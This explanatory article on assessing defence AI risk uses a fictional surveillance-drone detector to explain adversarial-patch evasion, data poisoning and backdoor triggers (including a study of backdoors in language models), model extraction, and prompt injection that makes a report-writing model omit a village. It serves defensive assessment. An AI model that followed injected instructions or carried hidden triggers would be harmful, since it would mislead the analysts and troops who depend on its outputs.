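# Assessing the risks of cyber attack and unintended behaviour in defence AI

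## What is being assessed, and by whom

A defence organisation assesses the risks of an AI system to decide whether it is safe and secure enough to use. These systems include software that recognises objects in surveillance imagery, planning tools for commanders, and language models in personnel departments. All of them face the usual problems of military computing, such as spies, faulty code and stolen passwords. Most also use trained models, which introduce a newer problem because nobody writes down the rules by which they reach their outputs. Developers train a model on many examples, adjusting it until its outputs are good enough, and then rely on it with inputs that were not among the examples.

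Two official documents shape much of present practice. Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD) issued *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) as a binding directive, but concedes in the cover note that it is in many ways something to aim for, since many of the supporting tools are still in development. The US Department of Defense (DoD, or the Pentagon), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has issued a guide to managing the cybersecurity risks of AI systems (DoD, 2025). The British directive covers safety, ethics and security together, whereas the American guide covers only security and leaves the performance of models to other documents.

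A fictional example helps explain the terms. A small, unarmed surveillance drone carries a camera and a computer. An image-recognition model on the computer draws a box around anything in the video that it classifies as a vehicle, but does not steer the drone. The drone sends the marked video by radio to an analyst on the ground, who decides what to report. A private company supplies the model, which it made by further training a publicly downloadable image model on hand-labelled aerial footage. Any figures given for this system are also fictional, but MOD lists object detection in surveillance among its examples of what the directive covers.

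### The terms

A *risk* is a possible harm, described by how likely it is and how bad it would be. For example, the aid might leave a hostile vehicle unmarked, and a patrol might drive into it. A *threat* is a person, group or event that could cause harm by exploiting a weakness, such as an enemy unit that jams and intercepts radio. A *vulnerability* is a weakness that a threat could exploit, such as an unencrypted video link. It may lie in the system, its data, its suppliers or the way people use it.

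A *hazard* is a condition that can lead to an accident without anyone intending it, such as fog over the search area. A *control* is a technical or organisational safeguard that lowers a risk, such as a password, a log of changes to the model, or a rule that the analyst also watches the unmarked parts of the video. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains with the controls in place. MOD rates each use of AI by impact and likelihood together and sets the level of approval by the residual risk, assuming that the controls are "working as intended". If a control is documented but not in place, the residual risk will look smaller than it is.

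Official usage is looser than these definitions. The glossary in the DoD guide has entries for "data card" and "trust" but none for risk, threat, vulnerability or hazard. Its list of threats to a model in service includes drift (accuracy decaying as conditions change) and configuration error as well as data poisoning (an enemy corrupting the training data). MOD instead broadens the word "hazard", extending its hazard analysis in a footnote to "safety and security hazards". A team that works from both documents can easily count one problem twice, or leave it out because each specialist assumed the other would cover it.

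### The layers of the system

The assessment covers six layers, of which the model is one. The data layer includes the labelled footage on which the company trained the model and the live video that the model processes in flight. The computing infrastructure comprises the processors, storage, networks and services that host the model, and DoD likens it to a security wrapper. The connected equipment for the drone aid is the camera, the radio and the analyst's workstation. The analyst is also a layer, as are the suppliers, whose work may have gone into any of the others.

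*Technical, Organisational, And Strategic Dimensions In Defence-Critical Contexts*, an essay on AI security in armed forces, argues that securing a model does not guarantee the security of the whole system in which people use it. Even if the company makes the model far harder to fool, the aid can still fail because the radio link delays the video by half a minute, or because the analyst, after a month of good results, has stopped looking at anything without a box around it. The essay lists such over-reliance among the main risks of military AI. Improving the model cannot remove this risk and may well increase it.

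Layers also interact in ways that inspecting each one separately would miss. A new camera may be better than the old one by every ordinary measure and still make the aid perform worse, because its images differ from those the company used to train the model. MOD gives this point as an example of accuracy in training data, saying that the footage should come from sensors with the same characteristics as those on the target system.

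### Three kinds of trouble

*Cyber attack* is deliberate interference with the system by an opponent, who may want it to give wrong outputs, stop working or leak secrets. *Unauthorised access* is reading, changing or using a system, model or dataset without permission, whether by an outsider or an insider. *Unintended behaviour* is anything an AI system does that its designers and users did not want. It can happen without an attacker.

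The first two partly overlap. An intruder who alters the model file has committed both. An employee of the supplier who copies the model to take to his next job has gained unauthorised access, but the aid works as well as before. An enemy who paints a confusing pattern on a truck attacks the aid without touching any computer, so passwords and encryption don't stop him.

Suppose the aid flies over a truck and draws no box. The truck may carry a painted pattern that defeats image recognition. *Technical, Organisational, And Strategic Dimensions In Defence-Critical Contexts* reports that the US Army Research Laboratory has shown that stickers on vehicles can prevent AI systems from identifying them as military targets, in both urban and forest settings. The demonstration does not establish how often this would work in the field, against a particular model, at a particular height and angle. Alternatively,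 somebody may have tampered with the model. It is also possible that nobody interfered, and the aid missed the truck because there was haze and the training footage contained very little of it.

On the analyst's screen, all three look like a truck without a box. The developers cannot simply find the reason by inspecting the model either. MOD accepts that it can be "difficult or impossible" to explain an individual decision in terms that people understand, and relies instead on testing to establish the overall level of risk.

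A hypothetical example shows how little a single miss reveals about whether the enemy caused it. Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass under the camera, and 20 of them carry a pattern that defeats the aid three times in four, causing 15 misses. If the aid also misses 5% of the other 980 vehicles for ordinary reasons, that adds 49 misses, so the enemy caused about 23% of the 64 total. If 100 vehicles carry the pattern instead, the enemy causes 75 misses and ordinary error causes 45, so the enemy's share rises to about 63%. The aid is the same in both cases. The share changes because of an assumption about how many vehicles carry the pattern, which no test of the model can supply.

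An investigation can narrow down the possible explanations. Technicians can compare a digital fingerprint of the model file on the drone with that of the approved version, and a mismatch shows that the file has changed. A match rules out a change after approval, but the approved version may itself have been trained on corrupted data. A second flight in clear weather can test whether haze was the cause, if the truck is still there.

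The causes can also combine. A pattern that fails to fool the model in sunshine may succeed in haze, where the model was already weak. *Measuring Security*, a training card made with the MOD's research laboratory Dstl, counts even accidental biases and errors as part of security if an adversary could exploit them. The assessor still has to distinguish the three kinds of problem, because their remedies differ. Errors caused by haze can be addressed by limiting when the aid may fly or by training the model on more footage. If someone has tampered with a file, the remedy is to restore a clean copy and find out who got in, and retraining the model would waste time.

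### Safety engineers and security specialists

The missed truck concerns both safety engineers and security specialists. Safety engineers, whose methods come from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, study how a system fails without anyone intending it: parts wear out, software contains mistakes, tired operators misread displays. They can often estimate the likelihood of a failure by counting past ones, because nobody chooses when a bearing cracks. Security specialists study what intelligent opponents would do, including how they look for cases the tests left out and change their methods when the defender responds. They traditionally classify harm by whether it affects confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody alters data or software without permission) or availability (the system works when people need it).

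The difference matters most when each profession assesses a rare failure. Suppose testers find that the aid misses vehicles parked at one odd angle to a wall, and that one in ten thousand test images shows such a scene. This is a small problem if it arises only by accident. But an enemy who learns of it can park every truck that way, and the frequency in the test images then no longer predicts the frequency in the field. Ordinary testing therefore gives a fair estimate of the likelihood of a hazard, but may give a very poor one for a threat.

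MOD tries to combine the two traditions. It requires AI systems to be reliable, meaning they behave acceptably in the conditions they were designed for; robust, meaning they respond appropriately to inputs outside those conditions; and secure. It warns that nobody can guarantee error-free behaviour even in the intended conditions. It also wants risk analyses to cover both "benign and adversarial environments", and security risks such as data poisoning to appear in the wider safety case (the structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use). This is surely right for AI, because corrupted data can produce the kind of failure that a safety engineer would otherwise attribute to chance.

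In daily work the two professions can disagree. A security specialist who finds a serious hole wants to close it quickly, while a safety engineer distrusts any change to a system that has already passed its tests. The DoD procedure addresses both concerns by requiring data scientists to retest the model after administrators fix serious findings in the infrastructure, to check that the fix has not harmed the model. This takes time, which the organisation may not have during a conflict.

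Neither tradition has a figure for how much protection is enough. *Measuring Security* says the answer depends on the intended use, the consequences of failure and the adversarial environment, and acknowledges that absolute security may be unattainable. This is sensible advice, but someone still has to judge how much protection is enough for a given system, so the choice of assessor matters a good deal.

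### The people

The *system owner* is the person or office responsible for the system. The owner states what the drone aid is for, decides who may use it and with what data, and needs to know how the mission would be affected if the aid failed. In Britain, a Senior Responsible Owner leads the project and reports serious risks to more senior officials.

The *developer* knows how the model was made, including details that an outside inspection would not easily recover, such as which kinds of terrain were scarce in the footage. MOD requires every model meant for real use to come with a record of its assumptions, known errors and weaknesses. The *cyber security team* examines how the organisation stores and transmits the data and the model, and who can access them, and adds safeguards such as encryption.

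*Testers* check whether the system does what its owner needs. The Australian Government's *Statement 3*, its civil guidance on AI skills, describes AI test engineers as specialists who verify and validate systems against business and technical requirements. MOD also requires a separate team to verify the model, using data kept apart from the data the developers used. If developers adjust a model until it passes a test, the pass is no longer good evidence of how the model will perform on new footage.

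The American *authorising official* accepts a system's residual cyber risk and permits its use, after a security assessor has reviewed the evidence. DoD states that these officials are "not responsible for model performance", although performance figures should inform their decisions. Britain's *Responsible AI Senior Officer* has a different job. According to MOD's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), 17 defence organisations, from the Army to the UK Hydrographic Office, have nominated one. These officers make sure that their organisation has suitable processes, training and routes for raising concerns, and they report on this every year. They do not develop, test or certify systems, and local teams manage most risks.

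So a model that performs badly in haze, without any enemy action, can end up being nobody's responsibility. It is not obviously the cyber team's problem, the American official who signs for cyber risk is not accountable for it, and the British senior officer's certification does not cover it. MOD partly addresses this by requiring teams to report both the remaining security weaknesses and the failure modes they cannot design out to one person, the "risk owner".

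The *supplier* often holds the evidence that everyone else needs. The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* proposes that suppliers record it in a standard document, a system card, which covers the supply chain, performance, security, and legal and ethical matters. Settling who is responsible for a failure is harder, and buyers should raise the question before one happens. *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, part of the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit, has buyers ask whether they and the supplier have agreed who is responsible, and who is accountable, if a bought system goes wrong in use.

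Finally, assessments can easily forget the analyst because she neither builds nor approves anything. Whittaker's *AI and Defence* summarises a handbook from the UK's Defence AI Centre that sorts the people involved into business, technical and user groups. The handbook stresses that all three need representation, so that testing covers operational as well as technical questions. An engineer can measure how many vehicles the aid misses, but the analyst is better placed to notice that nobody checks the unmarked video on a night shift.

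The same handbook presents assurance, the gathering of evidence about how far people can rely on a system, as a cycle. The steps of an assessment therefore run in order the first time and start again whenever the system, its surroundings or the enemy changes:

1. Draw the boundary of the system and list what connects to it.
2. Find the ways in which an opponent could attack it or gain access.
3. Find the ways in which it could fail with no opponent at all.
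4. Score and rank the risks, and choose controls.
5. Test whether the scores are right.
6. Check the suppliers, models and data.
7. Decide whether to accept the residual risk and permit use.
8. Monitor the system in service.

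## Drawing the system boundary and finding possible attacks

An assessor starts by deciding what counts as part of the system, because she will look for attacks only on what is inside that boundary. For the drone aid, the camera, the onboard computer, the model file, the radio link and the analyst's workstation plainly belong inside. The supplier's training computers are harder to place. The defence organisation neither owns nor runs them, but anyone who alters the model there also alters the aid. If the assessor draws the boundary around the drone and its ground station, she will examine the finished model file without asking who could have changed it while it was on the supplier's computers.

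For DoD, the infrastructure that hosts the model has a formal boundary and needs its own permission to operate. The model is a component within that boundary, and evidence about its security goes into the package that supports the infrastructure's permission. The same risk policy covers the computers on which developers train the model. DoD also wants organisations to assess every connection across the boundary and to hold a written agreement for each outside system that exchanges data with the AI system. The agreement settles who is in charge and helps network defenders avoid mistaking the AI system's traffic for an intruder's.

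Listing the drone aid's connections reveals more than listing its parts. Video comes down by radio, and the analyst's reports go to a headquarters network. A maintenance laptop loads new versions of the model, and a support engineer at the supplier can log in to the workstation remotely. The laptop is easy to overlook because it is connected to the drone for only ten minutes a month, but it can replace the whole model.

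The assessor then lists the information that the system holds and follows each type from its creation to its destruction. The aid holds live video, recorded flights, labelled training footage, the model, flight logs and the encryption keys for the radio. In following these, the assessor finds copies, such as an old version of the model on a test server. DoD also asks teams to consider what information reveals in aggregate. An enemy with half a year of clips can learn which roads the army watches and when, even if he would learn little from a single clip of an empty road.

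### How bad a loss would be

DoD takes its scale of harm from a 2004 federal standard, which has three levels: low for limited harm, moderate for serious harm, and high for severe or catastrophic harm. Each system gets separate ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability. These ratings determine the organisation's starting set of controls in CNSSI 1253, a catalogue for national security systems. The organisation can tailor this set to its mission, but it must record each change so that the authorising official can take it into account.

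DoD sets no standard rating for AI because the rating depends on the mission and the information involved. It says that confidentiality and integrity are often the main concerns, and that availability also matters where troops need information in time to act on it.

An assessor might rate integrity as high for the fictional drone aid, because a missing box could send a patrol towards a hostile vehicle and people could die. The rating leaves out the analyst's access to the unmarked video, though someone could argue that it justifies a moderate rating. Her watching the video is a control, and the team will take credit for it later when it works out the residual risk, so including it here would count it twice.

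Availability is moderate. If the boxes stop appearing, the analyst knows at once and can search the video herself, more slowly.

Confidentiality is also rated moderate, though this is the most disputable of the ratings. A leaked model does not immediately endanger a patrol, but it makes a pattern that defeats the aid much easier to design, so a loss of confidentiality can lead to a loss of integrity months later.

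The ratings depend on how the system is used, so they can change without any change to the software. If commanders begin to rely on the aid to warn moving convoys, for example, its availability rating rises to high. DoD recommends reviewing the ratings at least each time a system comes up for re-authorisation.

Teams also need to agree on vocabulary. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020) point out in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* that AI researchers often describe a flood of wrong outputs as an attack on availability, because it makes the system useless. A security specialist would classify the same attack as one on integrity. If an enemy fills the analyst's screen with false boxes until she switches the aid off, either label is defensible, but the attack should appear in the list only once.

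### Evasion

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the scene in front of the camera so that the model gives a wrong output. He needs no access to the drone or its network. A detector like the aid scores each candidate box for how likely it is to contain a vehicle, and the software discards boxes that score below a threshold. The attacker wants a pattern that pushes his truck's score below that threshold.

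In a white-box attack, the enemy has a copy of the model, so he can calculate how each small change to the pattern would change the score and keep adjusting the pattern until the score collapses. In a black-box attack, he has no copy and instead tries inputs on the working system and studies the outputs. That is impractical against the drone because the enemy cannot see the analyst's screen. He may still make progress by practising on a similar model, since the fictional supplier started from one that anybody can download.

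*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) studies white-box attacks on a system that finds cars from above. The system was YOLOv3, an older detector, which Woo and Lee trained on general photographs and then on overhead images of cars, much as the supplier made the aid. They designed a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres for the roof of a car, and a set of strips to lie on the ground around the car.

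They first pasted the patterns into images by computer. The detector's accuracy, on a standard measure that penalises both missed objects and false alarms, fell from 56% to 6% with the roof sheet and to 7% with the strips. A random pattern on the roof reduced accuracy to 20%, which is about 70% of the fall seen with the roof sheet. An enemy might therefore get part of the benefit from a colourful tarpaulin, without designing a pattern to fool the model.

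The outdoor trials used patterns printed on paper, three cars, and cameras about 40 metres up a building and on a drone at 60 metres. In a side street, the roof sheet cut the detector's average score to between 20% and 34% of its normal value. The strips, which had reduced the score most in the computer tests, cut it only to 43% in one trial and 75% in another. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips have to line up with the car, whereas the roof sheet moves with it. In a car park, the roof sheet cut the score to between 21% and 75% of normal, depending on the car and the light.

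These numbers show that the attack can survive printing and real daylight, but they do not measure the share of vehicles that the drone aid would miss. A lower score produces a miss only if it falls below the threshold, and Woo and Lee report average scores outdoors, without counting missed cars or testing a random pattern for comparison. They also cite an earlier study by Du and colleagues (2022) beside the outdoor results, so an assessor should check who ran those trials before counting the two papers as independent evidence.

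The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. Woo and Lee report that simulating fog, rain and other weather while designing a pattern does not make the pattern stronger. All six of their comparisons support this when strength is measured by the fall in scores, but in all six the patterns designed with simulated weather reduced the detector's accuracy more. Anyone assessing whether bad weather will protect the aid from painted trucks should therefore ask for the number of vehicles missed.

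When evasion succeeds, the defender gets no alarm and no suspicious entry in a log. Someone watching the unmarked video may have the best chance of noticing it, because a large, garish sheet on a roof can be conspicuous to a person even while hiding the truck from the software. Woo and Lee also propose searching vehicle surfaces for abnormal patterns and comparing consecutive frames, though they did not test either defence.

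### Poisoning

A poisoning attack happens before the system goes into service. The attacker must be able to change the training data or the training process. DoD distinguishes between adding new data, altering existing data or labels, and altering the learning process. The simplest poisoning attack on the drone aid would be to relabel some of the footage so that the model learns to treat certain trucks as background.

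Crude poisoning is easy to catch. *AutoDetect* (2025), a paper on poisoned object detectors in military use, explains that testers would notice a detector that always failed on one class of object. A backdoor is a greater worry because the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. Berghoff and colleagues give the example of a road-sign reader that classifies every sign correctly, except that it reads a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it as a speed limit. For the aid, the trigger might be an orange cross on a truck's roof. Ordinary test footage contains no orange crosses, so the model passes its tests, and the defender discovers the backdoor only when the enemy uses it, if at all.

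*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption that an attacker must corrupt a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make this attack harder as datasets grow. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, the company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models from scratch. The models ranged from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and the larger ones were given proportionally more text. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

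With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. With 100, the attack failed. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The pattern was similar when the later training of two existing models was poisoned so that the trigger made them comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data in that later training from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. This result may matter more to a defence organisation than the main one, because the organisation is more likely to adapt an existing model on a few thousand of its own documents than to train one from scratch.

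The study supports little beyond a warning about percentages. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because it is easy to measure, and they did not test whether a backdoor from early training survives the later training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. They say plainly that they did not demonstrate a complete attack. A different backdoor, which switched the model from English to German, slowly weakened when they continued training on clean text. Later writers have been less careful. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a paper on whether poisoned web text could make a finished AI agent take a harmful action, credits the 2025 study with showing that such backdoors survive later training.

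An assessor should not apply the figure of 250 to the drone either. *CIS-BA* (2025) reports a backdoor for object detectors that worked only when the attacker poisoned more than 0.9% of the data. If the supplier had 50,000 labelled images, the attacker would have to poison more than 450, which a saboteur in the labelling team could manage but a random check might catch. *BadDet+* (2026) proposes a stronger attack that makes marked objects vanish from a detector's output. It describes earlier attacks of this kind as having limited practical effect, partly because researchers had tried triggers only in fixed positions on an object. Those tests do not reflect the use of a cross on a real truck's roof, which turns with the truck.

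### Extraction

In an extraction attack, the attacker sends a model many inputs, records the outputs, and uses them to build a working copy of the model or to learn about its training data. European defence guidance groups such attacks under "oracle attacks". *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), a survey from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, describes the main variants. For example, if a model is unusually confident about an image, that image was probably in its training data. Attackers have also reconstructed recognisable pictures of people in the training data of some face-recognition models.

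The attacker needs to submit inputs and receive answers. Each request looks legitimate, so the defender's only clue may be the number of requests or their odd content. An enemy cannot send requests to the drone aid in flight, but if the supplier has put a demonstration version on its website for other customers, the enemy can upload as many pictures of trucks as the site allows. An assessor who drew the system boundary tightly around the drone would miss the website.

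In war, an enemy rarely copies a model for its own sake. The copy lets them design and test an evasion attack at leisure before painting their trucks to carry it out. DoD's threat list has separate entries for training a substitute model, verifying an attack and evading the model, but here they are consecutive steps of one operation.

### Prompt injection

The aid contains no language model, but suppose the unit adds one to the analyst's workstation to draft her reports from the marked video and from messages sent by patrols and allied units. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart, so an attacker can hide instructions in that material.

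An attacker doesn't need a password if he can get text to the model. He might use a captured radio to send a routine-looking message containing an instruction to leave a certain village out of all summaries. The report would still read well to the defender, and a log that records only who signed in would show nothing wrong.

The damage grows when the model is an agent, meaning that it can take actions such as searching files, sending messages or running code. Smith and Ingram cite a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, through which documents it consulted could have caused it to leak data. A flaw in LangChain, a popular toolkit for connecting language models to other software, allowed an attacker to run code of their choice. Smith and Ingram recommend limiting all automation in such systems. That is a sound default, but an agent must take some actions to be useful, so the assessor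 will have to settle which ones the mission needs.

Jailbreaking is a related attack in which the user writes prompts that get a language model to bypass its restrictions. Vetting users helps against jailbreaking, but not against prompt injection through a hostile sentence in an allied unit's message. The Pentagon guide has an entry for "injection attacks" but doesn't mention prompt injection by name. Security specialists have long used "injection" to mean inserting commands into a database or web form, so a team could address only that older problem and believe it had covered the entry.

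### Unauthorised access

The remaining attacks do not depend on anything specific to AI, although an intruder who gets into an AI system has some new options. Smith and Ingram mention slowing a model down, flooding its users with false alarms and degrading its accuracy. The intruder can also tamper with the software around the model. If the intruder alters the step that adjusts the brightness of each frame before the model processes it, the aid may perform badly even though the fingerprint of the model file still matches the approved version.

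*Stolen credentials* are passwords, keys or access cards that an attacker has obtained. If an engineer at the supplier enters her password on a fake sign-in page, the attacker gains her permissions and can copy the model, replace it, or change the training footage. The defender sees a valid login from her account, perhaps at an odd hour or followed by an unusually large download. Requiring a second proof of identity, such as a physical security key, would prevent the attacker from logging in with the password alone.

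*Insiders* already have authorised access, so an employee who copies the model before changing jobs may leave only activity that his role allows in the logs. Detecting him depends on limiting what any one person can do and on noticing changes in behaviour. People who label training images are also insiders, and Berghoff and colleagues advise checking their reliability and inspecting random samples of their work. They also note that up to 30% of the labels in a dataset may be wrong through carelessness, which makes deliberate errors hard to spot.

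*Service accounts* belong to programs that act on behalf of people. At the supplier, one such account might copy new footage to the training server every night. A strange login may go unnoticed because no person uses the account, and its password may stay the same for years because changing it could interrupt the work. DoD asks organisations to limit who can use a system and which operations each account can perform. The copying account should be able to add footage, but not delete old footage or open the folder that holds the finished models.

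An *over-privileged agent* is an AI agent whose account allows more than its task requires. The report-writing model needs to read the marked video and save a draft. If the installer has given it the analyst's own account to save time, it can also open her email and send messages to headquarters. An attacker who succeeds with prompt injection can then do all of these things without breaking into anything. The assessor should therefore read an agent's permissions as a list of what an enemy could do through it. She can also use this list to estimate the worst case without guessing how often injection works.

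*Theft of model weights* means copying the trained parameters, which for the drone aid sit in a single file. The original stays in place, so the owner may never find out. The thief might use a stolen password, an insider with a memory stick, or a crashed drone. Encrypting the file helps while the drone is switched off, but the computer has to decrypt the model to run it. Smith and Ingram describe an attack in which someone with physical access to a graphics processor (the kind of chip that runs most AI models) reads the unencrypted traffic to and from it and recovers an entire model. It is reasonable to assume that an enemy could gain physical access to a system that flies over its territory.

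Theft of a model is harder to remedy than theft of a password, which the owner can replace in minutes, because she cannot recall the thief's copy. Retraining her model would make that copy match it less closely, but retraining takes time and money, and she would have to test the new version again.

### Is intrusion more practical than attacking the model?

Smith and Ingram state that, "assuming cyber access", cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are "often more practical to achieve" than mathematical attacks. They cite earlier work for this claim, chiefly a 2023 paper whose title begins "Real attackers don't compute gradients", and offer no new measurements. They also caution that academic attacks on models may fail in real-world conditions.

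The claim is convincing for much of the drone aid's surroundings. The supplier has an office network and staff who click on links in emails. An intruder there can replace the model without knowing anything about machine learning, and this is more reliable than using a printed sheet, whose effect depends on the drone's height and the light.

But the condition assumes that the attacker already has access, which is the hard part. Getting into an encrypted radio link or an isolated military network may take months, while paint is cheap and needs no access. The comparison therefore gives different results for different parts of the same system. Records of past incidents will also tend to understate evasion, because intrusions often leave logs for investigators to find, while a truck that the aid missed because of its paint looks like any other miss.

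The two methods also work together. Woo and Lee had full knowledge of their target model, and an enemy would most likely get such knowledge by stealing the model. Smith and Ingram's claim is therefore a reason to start by protecting the model file and the accounts that can reach it, but not a reason to ignore evasion. This protection makes the model harder to replace and also denies the enemy the copy he would need to design a good pattern.

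### From a catalogue to a threat list

An assessor who relies on her own imagination will tend to list the attacks she has read about most recently. MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) is a public catalogue that reduces this problem. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, compiles it from real attacks and demonstrations by security researchers. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide from the security company Vectra AI, describes its structure. Tactics are the attacker's goals at each stage, such as getting in or stealing data, and techniques are the methods for reaching them. The catalogue also contains countermeasures and case studies.

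To use it, the assessor takes each component and connection inside the boundary and goes through the tactics one by one, asking which techniques an opponent could apply there. She strikes out those whose requirements he cannot meet, and writes down the reason. The surviving entries are still too general, so she rewrites each one as an event in her own system. For the drone aid, the list might include these:

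- An enemy unit paints its trucks with a pattern that it designed on the public base model, and the aid draws no box around them.
- An intruder with a supplier engineer's password copies the model, and the enemy uses the copy to improve the pattern.
- A labeller marks trucks with an orange cross as background, and the finished model misses them.
- An enemy recovers a crashed drone and reads the model from its hardware.
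- A message from a captured radio causes the report-writing model to leave out a village.

Since September 2025 the catalogue has also graded the evidence behind each technique. In MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the grade "feasible" means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting. The grades help assessors decide what to examine first, but they don't measure likelihood. For example, poisoning a military detector may lack a public case study because nobody has done it or because such an attack hasn't been discovered.

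The list also goes out of date. MITRE counted 66 techniques in its September 2025 release. By November there were 84, according to Vectra AI, and many of the new ones concerned AI agents. A team that finished its list for the report-writing model in September would have missed them. MITRE keeps a companion catalogue, ATT&CK, for intrusion into conventional computer systems, and MITRE's *Updates* (2026) describe an October 2026 release that adds techniques aimed at AI or using it. Assessing the drone aid requires both catalogues, because the intruder at the supplier will probably begin with ordinary methods and turn to the model later. MITRE (2026) has also begun writing code that imitates the listed attacks, starting with prompt injection against chatbots, so testers can try them safely.

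### The threat tables in the Pentagon guide

Appendix B of the Pentagon guide connects threats of this kind, mostly from ATLAS, to controls. It divides a system's life into four phases. The initial design phase has one entry, on compromised suppliers; development has four, deployment and use has 23, and monitoring has three. For each phase, DoD gives brief general guidance, then a long list of controls from CNSSI 1253, marking whether each applies to the infrastructure, the model or both.

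It does not match individual threats to individual controls, so the assessor has to do that herself. Take the entry for unauthorised access during development, which DoD describes as an unauthorised or malicious user gaining access to the training data or the model. For the drone aid, the system in question is the supplier's training server, and the people to consider are an outsider with a stolen password and a disloyal employee. From the more than one hundred controls listed for the phase, the assessor might begin with these:

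| Control in the guide | Applies to | What it could mean for the drone aid |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege (AC-6) | Infrastructure and model | Labellers can edit labels but cannot open the model folder |
| Monitoring accounts for atypical use (AC-2(12)) | Model | A download of the whole model at night alerts the security team |
| Dual authorisation for changes (CM-5(4)) | Infrastructure and model | Two people must approve a new version of the model |
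| Personnel transfer (PS-5) | Model | An employee who changes jobs loses access the same day |
| Encryption of stored information (SC-28(1)) | Model | A stolen disk does not reveal the footage or the weights |
| Integrity checks (SI-7(1)) | Model | A changed file no longer matches its recorded fingerprint |

The exercise shows which attacks each control stops. Encryption prevents a thief from reading the files on a stolen disk, but does not stop an employee whose account decrypts them. Dual authorisation can prevent one person from replacing the model, but not from copying it.

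The lists also have gaps. The list for deployed systems includes requiring staff to give a second proof of identity when they sign in, the obvious defence against a stolen password, but the development list omits it. Personnel screening is in the development list but not the one for deployed systems, although units in the field have insiders too. Organisations may well have these controls for other reasons, but a team that treated the lists as complete could still leave them out. DoD itself describes the appendix as only "a reasonable starting point".

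The entry for evasion in service is less helpful. DoD's general advice for that phase covers configuration, identification, encryption, contingency planning, scanning and monitoring, all of which protect the computers. The closest entries in the list of controls are role-specific training and checks on inputs and outputs. The assessor has to adapt these to counter painted patterns, by teaching the analyst what such patterns look like, having her watch the unmarked video at set intervals, and giving her a way to report a truck that the system failed to mark with a box.

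## Finding unintended behaviour before it happens

A list of attacks leaves out failures that happen without an attacker. These may well be more common for the drone aid, since it is likely to encounter haze more often than sabotage. The assessor also has less to start from than she did for attacks, where she had ATLAS. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations, suggests building a database of hazards common to AI systems, but as future work. Until one exists, it helps to know where such failures usually come from.

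### The main causes

The most familiar cause of unintended behaviour is training data that differ from the data the system receives in use. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a risk guideline by one of the agency's working groups, lists examples such as different weather, night instead of day, and a camera with another position or resolution. If the supplier filmed mostly in summer, the drone aid was trained on few images of trucks against snow and may treat a white roof as background.

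Careless testing can hide the mismatch. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so if the supplier shuffles all its frames and sets a tenth aside for testing, most test frames will have a near-duplicate in the training set. The model then scores well partly because it was trained on almost the same images. The working group calls this leakage. Splitting the footage by flight, so that no flight contributes to both sets, prevents this overlap, although every flight may still come from the same summer.

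Rare situations cause problems even when the data are representative, because such data contain few examples of them. Suppose, for illustration, that one image in 5,000 shows a truck half hidden under a bridge, and that the test set holds 2,000 images. There is about a 67% chance that the test set contains no such truck, and even a perfect score would then give no evidence of how the system handles one. The working group recommends collecting or simulating rare scenes, however improbable they are. This works for trucks under bridges, but developers cannot simulate scenes that they have not thought of.

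In *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, considers it infeasible to test an AI system in all foreseeable operating conditions. It therefore wants designers to acknowledge that the system may behave anomalously and to limit the consequences, for instance with a safety monitor, a conventional program that keeps the whole system within set bounds. The notice concerns AI that influences an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features, so the drone aid, which steers nothing, falls outside its main scope. The same idea is still easy to apply to the aid, since a few lines of ordinary code could measure the contrast of each frame and warn the analyst when haze makes the boxes unreliable.

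Without such a warning, the aid may give a wrong detection a high score. It scores each box, and people naturally read 0.9 as a nine-in-ten chance of a vehicle. That reading is correct only if about nine in ten such boxes contain one, which statisticians call calibration. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 180 of 200 boxes scored at 0.9 contain a vehicle in clear weather, but only 120 of 200 do in haze. The score is the same in both conditions, so an analyst who learned to trust it in clear weather will go on trusting it in haze.

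Drift is a mismatch between training and use that develops after the system enters service. It can happen when the enemy buys a new type of truck, or when the leaves fall and the roads look different from above. Kapusta and colleagues also include ageing equipment, such as a degrading sensor. Checking the model file's fingerprint will not reveal drift.

A badly specified goal is harder to spot, because the system does what its developers asked for. Suppose, for illustration, that the test footage contains 950 ordinary vehicles and 50 missile launchers, and the supplier keeps whichever version of the model finds the most vehicles overall. Version A finds 96% of the ordinary vehicles and 40% of the launchers, or 932 vehicles in all. Version B finds 90% of each, or 900. The supplier keeps A, which misses 30 launchers where B would have missed five. This is a common problem with unbalanced data.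 More training towards the same goal will not fix it, because the goal treats every vehicle as equally important.

The European Defence Agency's working group points out that a wrong result in one frame of a video may do no harm if the neighbouring frames are right, whereas a wrong result from a single photograph is final. Accuracy per frame, like the average scores in the roof-sheet trials, therefore does not show how many trucks the analyst would miss.

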